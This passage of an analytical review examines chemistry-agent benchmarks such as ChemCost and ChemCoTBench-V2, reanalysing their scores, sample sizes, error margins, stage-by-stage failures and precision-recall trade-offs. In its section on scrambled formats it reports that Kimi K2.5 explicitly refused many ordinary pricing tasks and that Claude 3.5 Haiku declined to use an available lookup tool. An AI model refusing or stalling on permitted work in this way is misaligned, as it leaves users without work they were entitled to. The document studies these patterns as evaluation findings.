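| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.3 | 23.5 | 16.1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| Average of the five agents | 29.1 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 15.5 | 15.1 |

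Rewriting the quantities lowered the agents' scores by less than a point on average. This small drop doesn't show that they are good at converting units, because under the purchasing rule, most conversion errors don't affect the score. A benchmark that priced reactions at 1 kg scale would test unit conversion properly, since the packs would have to match the quantities much more closely.

Renaming the ingredients also did little harm, probably because the molecular weight is still listed beside each name. TEA could mean triethylamine (molecular weight 101.2) or triethanolamine (149.2), and the name search returns each candidate's molecular weight. An agent can therefore identify the right one by matching the weights, without considering which base suits the reaction. A version that changed the names and removed only the molecular weights would be a stricter test of recognition.

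Missing fields affected the chemists much more than the agents. An agent can recalculate a molecular weight in one call, and for most ingredients a moderate error in it wouldn't change the pack. A missing yield is more serious, because the formula needs it and none of the tools supplies it. The agents lost very little, so the designers can't have removed the yield from many of the reactions the agents could price. It is unclear why the chemists lost 14 points.

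Changing the format did by far the most damage. It roughly halved the agents' average score, largely because they more often returned no cost at all. When the input was prose with scanning errors, the share of their answers within 25 per cent of the correct cost fell to 21 per cent. Adding the other three kinds of noise as well made almost no further difference to the agents but lowered the chemists' score by another ten points. Even then, the chemists did about as well as the best agent did on clean input.

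The chemists may have had an advantage in these comparisons because each of them priced the same reactions in every version. Someone who had already worked through the clean list could have remembered it when working on the scrambled one.

### Longer routes

Many products take several reactions to make, and some of ChemCost's records describe a whole route. The five agents' answers were within 25 per cent of the correct one 42 per cent of the time for a single step, 29 per cent for two steps, 16 for three, 11 for four and 13 for five. Each model's accuracy was about 24 or 25 percentage points lower on routes of three or more steps than on single reactions.

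The extra ingredients to look up in a longer route can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on single reactions stayed about the same whether there were two ingredients or six. By contrast, an agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each price right would get them all right 64 per cent of the time with two ingredients and 26 per cent with six.

The designers suggest that a longer list gives a fuller recipe, with familiar catalysts and bases that help guide an agent. The tolerance may also contribute. More ingredients mean more chances of a mistake, but one wrong price out of six usually makes up a smaller share of the bill than one out of two.

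Accuracy also fell as the product's molecular weight rose, possibly because heavier products need more unusual ingredients, whose names are harder to match. The formula can't cause the drop, because it divides the predicted and true costs by the same weight, which leaves the percentage error unchanged.

### How many reactions the agents priced

The scores suggest that the agents priced far fewer than 1,427 reactions. Each score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of reactions, so a small set allows only certain percentages. Qwen3.5-Plus's 50.6% is 41 out of 81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 49.4% is 40 out of 81.

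With 81 reactions, a score can take only 82 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, so an unrelated score would match one of them by chance about one time in twelve. Of the 35 scores for the five main agents in the two tables above, 33 match. The two that don't are both Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and elsewhere the paper gives one of them, 24.3, as 24.7, which is 20 out of 81.

The tool-free scores, the chemists' two scores on clean input, and the rates at which agents gave no answer instead match a total of 121 reactions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores match a total of 87.

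The chemists' hours also support this. To price six versions of each reaction within 30 hours, they would have had about 13 seconds per version with 1,427 reactions and two and a half minutes with 121.

This is an inference, and *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* contradicts it by describing the 1,427 reactions as those "used in the main experiments". A set of that size can produce any percentage with one decimal place, so no single score rules out 1,427. The chemists' scores on the noisy versions also don't match a total of 121. But it would be a remarkable coincidence for so many results from 1,427 reactions to fit a total of 81.

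The five agents' scores within 25 per cent average 42.0, the same as their accuracy on single-step reactions. The main results may therefore cover 81 single reactions, and the set of 121 may add 40 longer routes.

If so, the scores with and without tools came from different sets, but the conclusion still holds. Qwen3.5-Plus's best score without tools would be 9 correct answers out of 121. Even if all nine were among the 81 used for the agents, that would be only 11.1 per cent, against 50.6 with tools. The comparison with the chemists is less certain. They would have priced 81 of the 121 correctly, so their score on the agents' 81 could be anything from 50.6 to 100 per cent. Since longer routes are harder, at least for agents, the chemists' real lead is probably larger than the 16 points in the table.

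The smaller number matters most for the ranking of agents. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the margin of error on the difference between two independent scores. For scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* reactions each, it comes to

margin = 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

Applied to Qwen3.5-Plus's lead over four other agents, it gives these figures, in percentage points:

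| Qwen3.5-Plus compared with | Lead | Margin if *n* = 1,427 | Margin if *n* = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.2 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 15.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0 | 3.6 | 15.0 |

Three of the four leads would be well beyond chance with 1,427 reactions, but with 81, only the lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeds the margin, and only slightly. The lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro would be one reaction. Many of the differences between noisy versions are similarly small. DeepSeek's apparent improvement when names are altered is one reaction, and Kimi K2.5's improvement with altered quantities is four.

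These margins may be slightly too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that in simulations with 100 questions, standard 95 per cent intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which stays reliable in small samples. For 41 correct answers out of 81, it runs from 40 to 61 per cent.

However, the agents priced the same reactions, so comparing them reaction by reaction could give a clearer result. Qwen3.5-Plus would have 11 more correct answers than Kimi K2.5. That lead would be convincing if Qwen got everything right that Kimi did and 11 more, but it could easily be luck if Qwen got 30 right that Kimi missed and missed 19 that Kimi got right.

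Only 16 per cent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, according to a count cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). ChemCost's designers put error bars on their results for route length using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. But Arawjo warns against using that method on small samples, as do Bowyer and colleagues, and ChemCost has few of the longer routes. The full benchmark has at most 138, counting every record from a route collection and every one the designers wrote. If the agents priced only 40, there were about ten for each length from two to five steps. The fall from 42 per cent to the low teens is too large to be noise, but the rise from 11 to 13 per cent between four and five steps can't be distinguished from noise.

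## Finding the step that failed

An agent that misprices a reaction may have looked up the wrong substance, missed a quote, bought the wrong pack or made a mistake in the sum, and its final figure doesn't show which. *ChemArgus* notes that the best-known chemistry benchmarks have the same limit because they grade only the final answer.

One way to find the faulty step is to grade each step only on the cases that got through the earlier ones. The result is a *conditional pass rate*. Suppose an agent has to price 100 ingredients:

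| Step | Reach it | Pass it | Share of all 100 | Conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the substance | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Find its quotes | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| Choose the right pack | 60 | 45 | 45% | 75% |

Of the 55 failures, 40 happened before the agent had to choose a pack, and it chose correctly for three quarters of the remaining ingredients. Choosing the pack looks like the weakest step when its success rate is calculated over all 100 ingredients, because that rate includes the earlier failures. Multiplying the conditional rates gives the overall success rate, 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45.

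Conditional rates are harder to compare between agents, because each agent reaches a given step with a different set of cases. An agent that recognises only common chemicals takes only those to the quote search, where they are probably also easier to find. It may therefore score higher on the quote search than an agent that recognises every chemical.

### ChemCost's four stages

*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* divides the five main agents' runs on clean input into four stages, with these conditions for passing:

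- *Grounding*: the agent's final list of ingredients includes the ingredient, under a name that the benchmark can match.
- *Quote retrieval*: the agent requested quotes with a name or SMILES string that leads to the right database entry.
- *Pack selection*: the cost of the agent's choice is within 5 per cent of the correct one.
- *Aggregation*: the agent's own listed prices, put through the cost formula, give its final answer to within 10 per cent.

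The figures for the first three stages are percentages of ingredients, and each depends on the one before. The figure for aggregation is a percentage of whole reactions and doesn't require the prices to be right, so it isn't multiplied with the others.

| Agent | Grounding | Retrieval | Pack | First three multiplied | Aggregation | Final cost within 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.1 | 54.3 | 66.2 | 30.6 | 21.6 | 49.4 |
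| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 20.2 | 3.1 | 34.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.0 | 78.7 | 48.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.6 | 76.3 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 33.8 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 67.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 12.1 | 38.3 |

The designers conclude that each agent has its own weak point. DeepSeek often fails to request quotes for chemicals it has identified, Qwen breaks the pack rule, and Claude's totals seldom follow from its prices. Such comparisons need care. Kimi has the highest rate in the retrieval column and DeepSeek the lowest, but DeepSeek retrieved quotes for 46 per cent of all ingredients and Kimi for only 28 per cent.

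The multiplied rates also differ greatly from the final scores. GPT-5's multiplied rate implies that it chose the right pack for about one ingredient in 500. The share of reactions with every pack right should normally be even lower, because most reactions have several ingredients. Yet GPT-5 priced 38 per cent of the reactions to within 25 per cent. Qwen has the best final score but the second-lowest multiplied rate.

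### Why the stages and the final scores disagree

Some answers with wrong packs still fall within the final score's tolerance, but this explains only part of the gap. Qwen got within 1 per cent of the correct cost for 16.0 per cent of reactions, which normally requires every pack to be right. Unless those reactions had unusually few ingredients, about 16 per cent of all ingredients should have passed the three stages, but only 7 per cent did.

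Missing fields are a better explanation. The agent returns a cost and, separately, a list of ingredients with the packs it chose. The agent can leave the pack sizes and prices blank, and the cost score doesn't depend on the list. An agent that did everything correctly but returned only the cost would therefore get full marks for the cost and fail every stage.

Claude got 11.1 per cent of the costs right to within 1 per cent but passed the aggregation test 3.1 per cent of the time. A correct cost with a complete list of correct prices always passes that test, so if both figures cover the same reactions, most of Claude's correct costs came with an incomplete or incorrect list.

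The list makes the grounding rate doubtful too. The clean prompt names every ingredient, so an agent can pass by copying the names without knowing what they refer to. An agent can also identify every substance, get stuck on the quotes and be recorded as failing at grounding, because the instructions tell an agent that can't finish to return an empty list. The five agents' grounding rates are in the reverse order of how often they returned no cost, from DeepSeek (7.4 per cent) to GPT-5 (54.5 per cent), so the column may mostly measure which agents finished.

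Strict matching probably adds some false failures. An ingredient fails if the agent used a name that isn't in the benchmark's synonym index, and a pack fails if the agent used another supplier's price that differs by more than 5 per cent.

The samples may also differ, as the 81 and 121 reactions inferred earlier suggest. The paper's main results include the share of correct ingredients that each agent listed, which is almost the same measure as grounding. DeepSeek's share is 38.5 per cent, but its grounding figure is 85.1. GPT-5's share is 32.8 per cent, but its grounding figure is 15.6. Such similar measures shouldn't differ by a factor of about two, in opposite directions, on the same runs. Using the lower figure for DeepSeek reduces its product from 31 to 14 per cent.

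No stage covers the conversion of equivalents into grams, because the agents don't reliably report the masses and most conversion errors don't change the pack.

### Too many calls or too few

The record of tool calls is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what an agent put in its final list. Across the tool-using agents, the average number of calls per reaction correlates with accuracy at 0.98, but the correlation drops to about 0.77 without the agents that hardly called any tools.

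For most individual agents, however, failed runs had more calls than successful ones: 52 per cent more for Qwen3.5-Plus, 38 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7 for Kimi K2.5. The extra calls were mostly quote lookups. The designers infer that the agents kept searching without settling on a pack. Every ingredient in ChemCost has at least one valid quote, so an agent that can't find one is either searching under the wrong name or overlooking it in the results.

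Route length could also explain why failed runs have more calls. Longer routes have more ingredients to look up and lower accuracy, so failed runs would have more calls on average even if no agent ever got stuck. Running each agent several times on the same reaction and comparing its failures with its successes would show which explanation is right.

GPT-5's failed runs had about 14 per cent fewer calls than its successful ones. The model may have stopped too soon or used remembered prices instead of looking them up. Harder reactions can't explain this pattern, since they would increase the number of calls.

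### Grading the calls themselves

ChemToolBench grades each call against a known correct one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CheMatAgent*, built it around 137 tools for chemistry and materials science. They had a language model write the tool calls first and then a question that requires them, so the right tool, inputs and returned values are known in advance. GPT-4o judges whether the final answer agrees with the reference. These are the percentages for chemistry questions that need only one call (the figure for inputs is F1):

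| Model | Right tool | Right inputs | Right value returned | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 95.5 | 90.7 | 86.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.3 | 96.2 | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 90.5 | 81.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ChemToolBench | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 69.3 |

Training raised the small Llama model's rate of correct returned values by 13 percentage points, but its rate of correct final answers by only 6. The model had the right value for 94.5 per cent of questions but answered only 69.3 per cent correctly, so for at least 25 per cent of questions it had the right value and still gave a wrong answer. More training on tool calls would therefore do little for this model. Newer models have replaced all four models, but the method still works.

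Checking returned values also catches some errors that don't show up in a log of successful calls, such as Crucible's tool runs that finished normally with the wrong chemistry. However, each question has only one approved sequence of calls, so on questions that need several tools, an agent that reaches the right answer by another route loses marks for its choice of tools.

### The same task from a name or a SMILES string

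Researchers can also isolate a step by giving a task with and without it. *ChemGraph* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2025) describes an agent system at Argonne National Laboratory that runs molecular simulations. Five of its test tasks come in two versions, one starting from a molecule's name and the other from its SMILES string. The name version needs one extra call to convert the name into a SMILES string.

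| Task | Subtasks from a name | Subtasks from SMILES | Molecules per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate 3D coordinates | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Find the most stable shape | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Calculate vibrations | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Calculate Gibbs free energy | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Find the shape and save it to a file | 4 | 3 | 15 |

If a model does worse with names, the conversion is the likely cause. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored above 87 per cent on every task in both versions, so names gave them little trouble. Qwen2.5-14B's lowest score was 60 per cent with names, on Gibbs energy, and 73 per cent with SMILES strings. With 15 molecules, that is a difference of only two correct answers, which is weak evidence of a problem with name conversion. Every task except the search for the most stable shape also used randomly chosen molecules, so the two versions may not have contained the same ones.

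A separate test of conversion alone is more informative because Pham and colleagues examined the failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes wrote the SMILES string from memory or declined to use the lookup tool. Given 1-(2-methylphenyl)-3-(3-methylpyridin-2-yl)urea, it treated the tool as accepting only common names and didn't look up the compound, although the data was available. Qwen2.5-14B usually called the tool correctly but then copied the result incorrectly. The same kind of failure lowered the trained Llama model's score on ChemToolBench.

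Two harder tasks require the agent to combine many correct steps. To calculate the Gibbs energy of a reaction, it needs the energy of each compound, which takes a total of 9 to 12 calls. GPT-4o-mini got 93 per cent of single compounds right. If its errors were independent, it should have got about 80 per cent of reactions with three compounds right (0.93³) and about 75 per cent of those with four (0.93⁴), but it averaged 20 per cent.

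Pham and colleagues then divided the work. One agent planned the calculation, others handled one compound each, and a last one combined short summaries of their results. With the same tools, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 20 to 93 per cent, so the individual calculations can't have been the main problem. They blame the growing volume of text, since a single agent has to process every compound's coordinates and vibrations when it needs only one energy from each. They tested just ten reactions, three times each, but the rise is far too large to be chance.

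ChemGraph's leaderboard covers newer models but has only 14 questions in eight categories. In April 2026, GPT-4o ranked first with 75 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58. These scores are averages across the categories, four of which have only one question. GPT-4o got nine questions right and GPT-5.4 got eight. GPT-5.4, two of its predecessors and Claude Opus 4.6 failed the same two simulation questions that GPT-4o passed. This may have more to do with the questions or their grading than with chemistry.

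### Search-resistant questions and single skills

ChemInsight compares how well models solve complex problems with how well they perform simple skills. Hu and colleagues wrote 203 *search-resistant* questions, whose answers a chemist can't find directly through a search engine or in professional databases such as SciFinder and Reaxys. A correct answer should therefore require reasoning. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, earned 27.8 per cent of the points, while human experts earned 36.3 per cent.

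The questions come in 50 bundles, and 23 of these have linked questions of increasing difficulty. For the linked bundles, a *depth score* rewards models that get all the way through:

depth = 2 × points earned × sin³(π*ω*/2)

where *ω* is the share of the bundle that the model completed. A complete six-point bundle earns 12, but half of one earns 2 × 3 × 0.354 = 2.1. Two models with the same number of correct answers can thus have quite different depth scores, depending on whether those answers fall in the same bundles.

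Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-5 engages more deeply than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it has a higher depth score (6.9 per cent against 5.9) with almost the same number of points. The difference, one per cent of the scale, is about five depth points, less than half of what a model earns for one complete six-point bundle. The depth score also doesn't show which question a model failed on, although the individual marks would.

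Hu and colleagues explain the low scores using the separate diagnosis set, whose 50 questions each test a single skill. On that set, models did worst at converting common names to SMILES strings, and many of the harder questions require a SMILES string as the answer.

The two sets test slightly different skills. One of the published search-resistant problems gives the starting material of a gold-catalysed reaction as a SMILES string. The model has to work out what the reaction does and write the structure of the product, but it could do this without remembering which structure belongs to a common name.

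The same problem shows how a faulty question can make a model seem weak at a skill. The second part is meant to change the starting material, and the answer key explains the different product by a four-membered ring. But the question prints the same string as in the first part, which has a three-membered ring (`C2CC2`) instead of a four-membered one (`C2CCC2`). A model that read the string correctly would probably lose the mark, and the results would count this as an error in writing SMILES.

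ChemInsight can therefore identify skills that a model generally lacks, but it can't show that a missing skill caused a particular wrong answer. To show that, Hu and colleagues could ask the model to describe each product in words as well as in SMILES. A model that described the right molecule but wrote the wrong string would have failed at the notation.

### Right answers with wrong steps

ChemCoTBench-V2 grades the steps of the same answer that it scores. The first ChemCoTBench, by Li and colleagues, had 1,495 problems. *From Answers to States* expands it to 5,620, on understanding and editing molecules, improving their properties and predicting reactions. The model must fill in a template with a fixed series of steps, and programs grade three things:

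- whether the final answer is right
- whether the model followed the template
- whether the contents of the steps are right

One set of tests checks the steps without an answer key. For example, RDKit can check that a string describes a possible molecule or that a ring count is correct. Another set compares each step with a reference solution. The whole series fails if any test fails.

The eight models tested followed the template almost perfectly, but their steps were often wrong even when their answers were right. When asked whether two SMILES strings stand for the same molecule, they answered correctly 86.9 per cent of the time on average, but matched the reference at every step only 29.9 per cent of the time.

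Lucky guesses account for some of this, because there are only two possible answers. A model that solved 29.9 per cent of the problems properly and guessed the rest would score about 65 per cent, which leaves 22 points unexplained. The template may account for some of those, because it requires RDKit's canonical SMILES string for each molecule. A model may correctly identify two strings as the same molecule even if it can't write the canonical string without running software.

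A further experiment tested the effect of supplying correct intermediate results. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 64 per cent of these problems right when it answered directly, 86 per cent with the template, and 100 per cent when the prompt also included those results. It always drew the right conclusion from them, so its difficulty was evidently in producing them. The rise from 64 to 86 per cent also shows that the template changes the performance it is used to measure, because a model that has to write out its steps may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

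On other tasks, the step scores show which operations failed. When models added a group to a molecule or removed one, their most common errors were in tracking the number of rings (28 to 30 per cent of cases) and the atoms other than hydrogen (about 17 per cent). When they changed a molecule to improve its properties, they described the change of functional group correctly about 99 per cent of the time, but failed the test for preserving the molecule's core in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. A developer could respond, for example, by having RDKit recount the rings after every edit.

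When asked to rank three sets of reaction conditions by yield, the models apparently had no idea which was best. They picked the best set about 35 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 33. A random order would be entirely right 17 per cent of the time. The models' steps passed 99.4 per cent of the checks that need no answer key, but matched the reference only 11.6 per cent of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that models have general chemical knowledge and can't apply it to the reaction in question. But no analysis of the steps can reveal more than that the models apparently didn't know which conditions were best.

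The paper reports that, on problems that require improving two properties at once, models achieve each improvement about 71 per cent of the time but both together less than 10 per cent of the time. This comparison can't be right as it stands, because two improvements that each occur in 71 per cent of cases must occur together in at least 42 per cent. The figures must come from different criteria or different molecules.

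GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given the correct answers when they drafted the reference solutions, and a model that takes another valid route fails the comparison. When three chemists judged the steps of 300 solutions, the program's verdicts matched the majority's 87.4 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the chemists agreed with one another (90.1 per cent). That is good for a single step, but errors compound in the all-steps score. If every disagreement were a correct step marked wrong, and these errors were random, a perfect five-step solution would pass only 0.874⁵ = 51 per cent of the time. In practice, the disagreements were concentrated in tasks with several valid routes, such as choosing reactants and ranking conditions, so the step scores are more reliable for counting rings than for planning a synthesis.

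## When recall and precision move in opposite directions

A ChemCost agent returns a cost for the reaction and a list of its ingredients, and the benchmark scores the list for precision and recall. Adding tools changed both scores, but differently for each model. The table compares the scores, in per cent, from runs with step-by-step reasoning and no tools with those from runs with ChemCost's four tools.

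| Model | Precision, no tools | Precision, tools | Recall, no tools | Recall, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 82.8 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.8 | 59.9 | 87.2 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.5 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 51.7 |

*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* suggests that agents with tools often report fewer substances but ground them better, because they have to match each name to a database entry before using it. Qwen's results fit this explanation, since every substance it listed was correct. The other two models' results don't fit, because removing bad entries through lookups should have raised precision, but it fell by 22 points for DeepSeek and 19 for Claude.

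Claude's lists didn't get shorter with tools either. If the figures pool all the lists, then for every 100 substances in the answer key, Claude listed about 67 without tools (14 wrong) and 86 with tools (34 wrong). With tools, DeepSeek listed fewer correct substances and slightly more wrong ones.

### Ten invented reactions

An agent's precision can rise and its recall fall without any change in how well it identifies substances. Suppose ten reactions have four ingredients each, 40 in all. Agent A lists four substances for every reaction. It gets all 20 right on the five easy reactions but only 12 of 20 on the five hard ones, with at least one mistake in each hard reaction. Agent B gives the same answers as A on the easy reactions and returns nothing for the hard ones. Agent C answers all ten but lists only the two ingredients it is surest of for each reaction, and these are always right.

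*Coverage* is the share of cases that an agent answers.

| Agent | Listed | Correct | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Recall among answered | Complete lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

B knows nothing that A doesn't. By abstaining on the hard reactions, it avoids eight wrong entries and loses twelve right ones, so its precision rises to 100 per cent and its recall falls to 50. C has the same two scores as B, but a chemist could price five reactions from B's lists and none from C's. The difference shows up only when recall is split into two parts:

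recall = coverage × recall among answered cases

This is exact when every reaction has the same number of ingredients. Otherwise, coverage has to give more weight to reactions with longer lists.

When an agent abstains, it misses items but adds no false ones, so its recall falls and its precision doesn't change. An agent that never answers has a precision of 0/0, which *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) sets to zero for convenience. ChemCost can't be setting precision to zero for each empty list, because Qwen3.5-Plus has a precision of 100 per cent despite giving no cost for 27 per cent of the reactions.

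A very cautious agent can therefore have perfect precision but very low recall. When the designers scrambled the format of the input, Qwen3-14B scored 100 per cent for precision and 0.4 per cent for recall. It was probably tested on 81 reactions with about six substances each, in which case it named two substances correctly in the whole test.

### How much abstention explains

Because an agent that can't finish should return an empty list, dividing recall by coverage gives an estimate of recall among the answered reactions, on three assumptions: agents that gave no cost also gave no list, the answered reactions had the usual number of ingredients, and the two published figures cover the same reactions. These are the estimates for clean input, in per cent:

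| Agent | Abstained | Recall | Estimated recall among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.4 | 38.5 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 27.3 | 54.3 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9 | 51.7 | 73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5 | 44.1 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5 | 32.8 | 72 |

GPT-5's recall is 21 points below Qwen's, but nearly all of that gap disappears when only the reactions they answered are counted. DeepSeek is the exception because it seldom abstained but still listed fewer than half of the ingredients.

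The same method suggests that tools affected the three models differently. If tools had only made Qwen abstain more, its recall would have fallen from 90.8 to about 66 per cent, so abstention accounts for roughly 25 of the 37 points it lost. For DeepSeek, abstention accounts for only about 6 of 49 points. More abstention alone would have lowered Claude's recall to 38 per cent, but it stayed at 52, which suggests that tools made its lists more complete when it did answer. These comparisons assume that the models always returned a list when they had no tools. Claude probably didn't always do so, because its recall was only 8.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a cost directly, without step-by-step reasoning.

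The weakest assumption is that the figures cover the same reactions. The abstention rates are consistent with a total of 121 reactions, but the same agents' cost scores are consistent with 81. If the total for abstentions is 121, GPT-5 abstained on 66. If the 81 reactions are part of that set, between 26 and 50 of GPT-5's abstentions are among them, and its recall on the reactions it answered could be anywhere from 48 to 86 per cent. The estimate for DeepSeek is also doubtful because its recall conflicts with its much higher grounding rate.

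### Copying names and leaving out solvents

As in the grounding stage, a model can fill in its list by copying the names from the clean prompt. Qwen3.5-Plus reached 98.4 per cent recall when it had no tools and the prompt only asked for the cost. That score shows the model can find the names in a list, but it is a poor measure of recognition.

Its precision in that run was only 70.2 per cent, which copying doesn't explain. For every 100 substances in the answer key, Qwen listed about 42 that were wrong. These were probably things that the prompt mentions but the key leaves out, such as the reaction's product. They can't have been correct names that the grader failed to match, because the grader would then have counted the same substances as missing, and it found hardly any missing.

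Solvents are another possibility. The designers say that solvents count when they score the lists, although they don't count towards the cost. An agent could reasonably leave them out, because the prompt excludes them from the cost and asks for a pack and a price for each listed item. A reaction with three purchased ingredients and one solvent would score as follows, in per cent:

| Agent's list | Precision and recall, solvent in the key | Precision and recall, solvent not in the key |
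|---|---|---|
| All four substances | 100 and 100 | 75 and 100 |
| Only the three it buys | 100 and 75 | 100 and 100 |

With tools, Qwen had 100 per cent precision and an estimated 75 per cent recall among the reactions it answered. Those scores would fit a case where Qwen left out solvents and the answer key included them. Without tools, it had 70 per cent precision and 98 per cent recall, which looks more like Qwen included solvents and the key left them out. The same key can't both include and leave out solvents, so they don't fully explain the scores. Still, some of the change between the two runs may reflect which kinds of chemicals Qwen included in its lists, rather than how well it identified chemicals.

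An agent that searches a database may also report a substance under the name it finds there instead of the one in the prompt. If the benchmark's synonym index lacks that name, the substance counts as both a false entry and a missing one, which lowers both precision and recall. This could partly explain DeepSeek's results.

Results from the version of ChemCost with altered names support the idea that an agent's list score can fall without a matching fall in its ability to identify ingredients. Claude's recall fell from 51.7 to 33.0 per cent in that version, and Kimi's from 44.1 to 28.7. But the share of costs within 10 per cent of the right answer fell by less than a point for Claude and by under four for Kimi. An agent that had failed to identify that many more ingredients would have struggled to price the reactions. Asking for a database number or a SMILES string instead of a name would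 test recognition better, because the agent couldn't copy either from the prompt.

### Scrambled formats

Format noise (prose or scanning errors) makes copying harder. It also increased abstention the most, by 26 points on average, while no other single kind of noise increased it by more than six. The figures are percentages, with clean input first and altered format second.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
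|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.9 → 75.5 | 38.5 → 27.8 | 7.4 → 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 100.0 → 69.9 | 54.3 → 20.4 | 27.3 → 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2 → 75.9 | 51.7 → 20.4 | 28.9 → 57.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4 → 84.7 | 44.1 → 17.0 | 35.5 → 69.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.5 → 59.6 | 32.8 → 7.0 | 54.5 → 75.2 |

Claude's precision rose by 16 points while its recall fell by 31. Scanning errors are unlikely to have helped Claude identify chemicals. Like Agent B, it may have stopped answering the reactions on which it used to make mistakes. But abstention doesn't fully explain its lower recall, because its estimated recall among answered reactions also fell, from 73 to 47 per cent. DeepSeek's hardly changed (42 to 40), so nearly all of its loss came from answering less often. Qwen and GPT-5 returned fewer lists and made more errors in those they returned.

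The agents abstained for different reasons. DeepSeek mostly ran out of its 40 steps. Qwen and Claude nearly always stopped without finishing the task. Kimi explicitly refused in 71 per cent of its abstentions and ran out of steps in the rest. A higher step limit might therefore help DeepSeek but would do nothing for most of Kimi's abstentions. (Kimi's refusals came with scrambled text, unlike those in ChemAbacus, which the type of molecule seemed to trigger.)

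A failure of the grading program can also look like abstention. ChemCost records no answer if its program can't find a valid positive number in the response. Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had this problem in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, when they asked models to sort news articles by topic. Their first program missed many of one model's answers because the model explained its choice instead of giving only the label. They now report the rate of unreadable outputs separately, and use F1 on the readable outputs only for diagnosis, because the unreadable ones may be concentrated in certain topics.

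### Naming the ingredients and pricing them

A good ingredient list doesn't guarantee an accurate cost. In the run where Qwen had 98.4 per cent recall, it got only 1.7 per cent of the costs within 25 per cent of the right answer. DeepSeek, reasoning step by step without tools, had 87.2 per cent recall and 4.1 per cent cost accuracy. ChemLLM-20B, a chemistry-trained model, had 89.0 per cent precision and 54.1 per cent recall with tools but never got a cost right.

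The designers describe this as a gap between recognition and computation. They conclude that recognizing the chemicals is not the main bottleneck, and that chemistry training improves recognition but doesn't help with procurement. Copying weakens both conclusions, because a model can score well on the lists without recognizing anything. ChemLLM's recall is also no better than Qwen3.5-Plus's with tools, and far below Qwen's without them. The gap doesn't show that the models were bad at computation either, since without tools they had no supplier prices to calculate with.

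When the agents had tools, their cost accuracy fell further behind their component precision as the input got noisier. The ratio of cost accuracy to component precision dropped from 0.64 when the prompt gave quantities in mol% to 0.26 when it was prose with scanning errors. With the noisy prose, most of the substances the agents listed were correct, but they got only 21 per cent of costs within 25 per cent of the correct value.

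But the ratio compares a figure that ignores abstentions with one that counts them as failures, so it falls whenever agents abstain more. On average, the five agents answered 69 per cent of reactions with clean input and 43 per cent with an altered format, while their accuracy within 10 per cent fell from 29.1 to 15.5 per cent. Dividing accuracy by the share of reactions answered gives about 42 and 36 per cent for the answered reactions alone. Abstention therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 points lost, provided the accuracy and abstention figures cover similar reactions. Format noise mostly stopped the agents from producing a cost, and had much less effect on the accuracy of the costs they did produce.

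For this comparison, the designers report 63 per cent recall with mol% and 49 per cent with scanned prose. In the main results, however, the five agents average 41 per cent with altered quantities and 19 per cent with an altered format. The higher figures would make sense if they left out the abstentions and so used a smaller denominator.

### Combining precision and recall

When one agent has higher precision and another has higher recall, people usually compare them by F1, which combines the two measures. Christen and colleagues advise against ever reporting F1 alone, because different pairs of precision and recall can give the same F1. But reporting all three wouldn't distinguish Agents B and C, which have identical precision and recall.

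A weighted version lets the user decide how much recall matters compared with precision:

F*β* = (1 + *β*²) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall)

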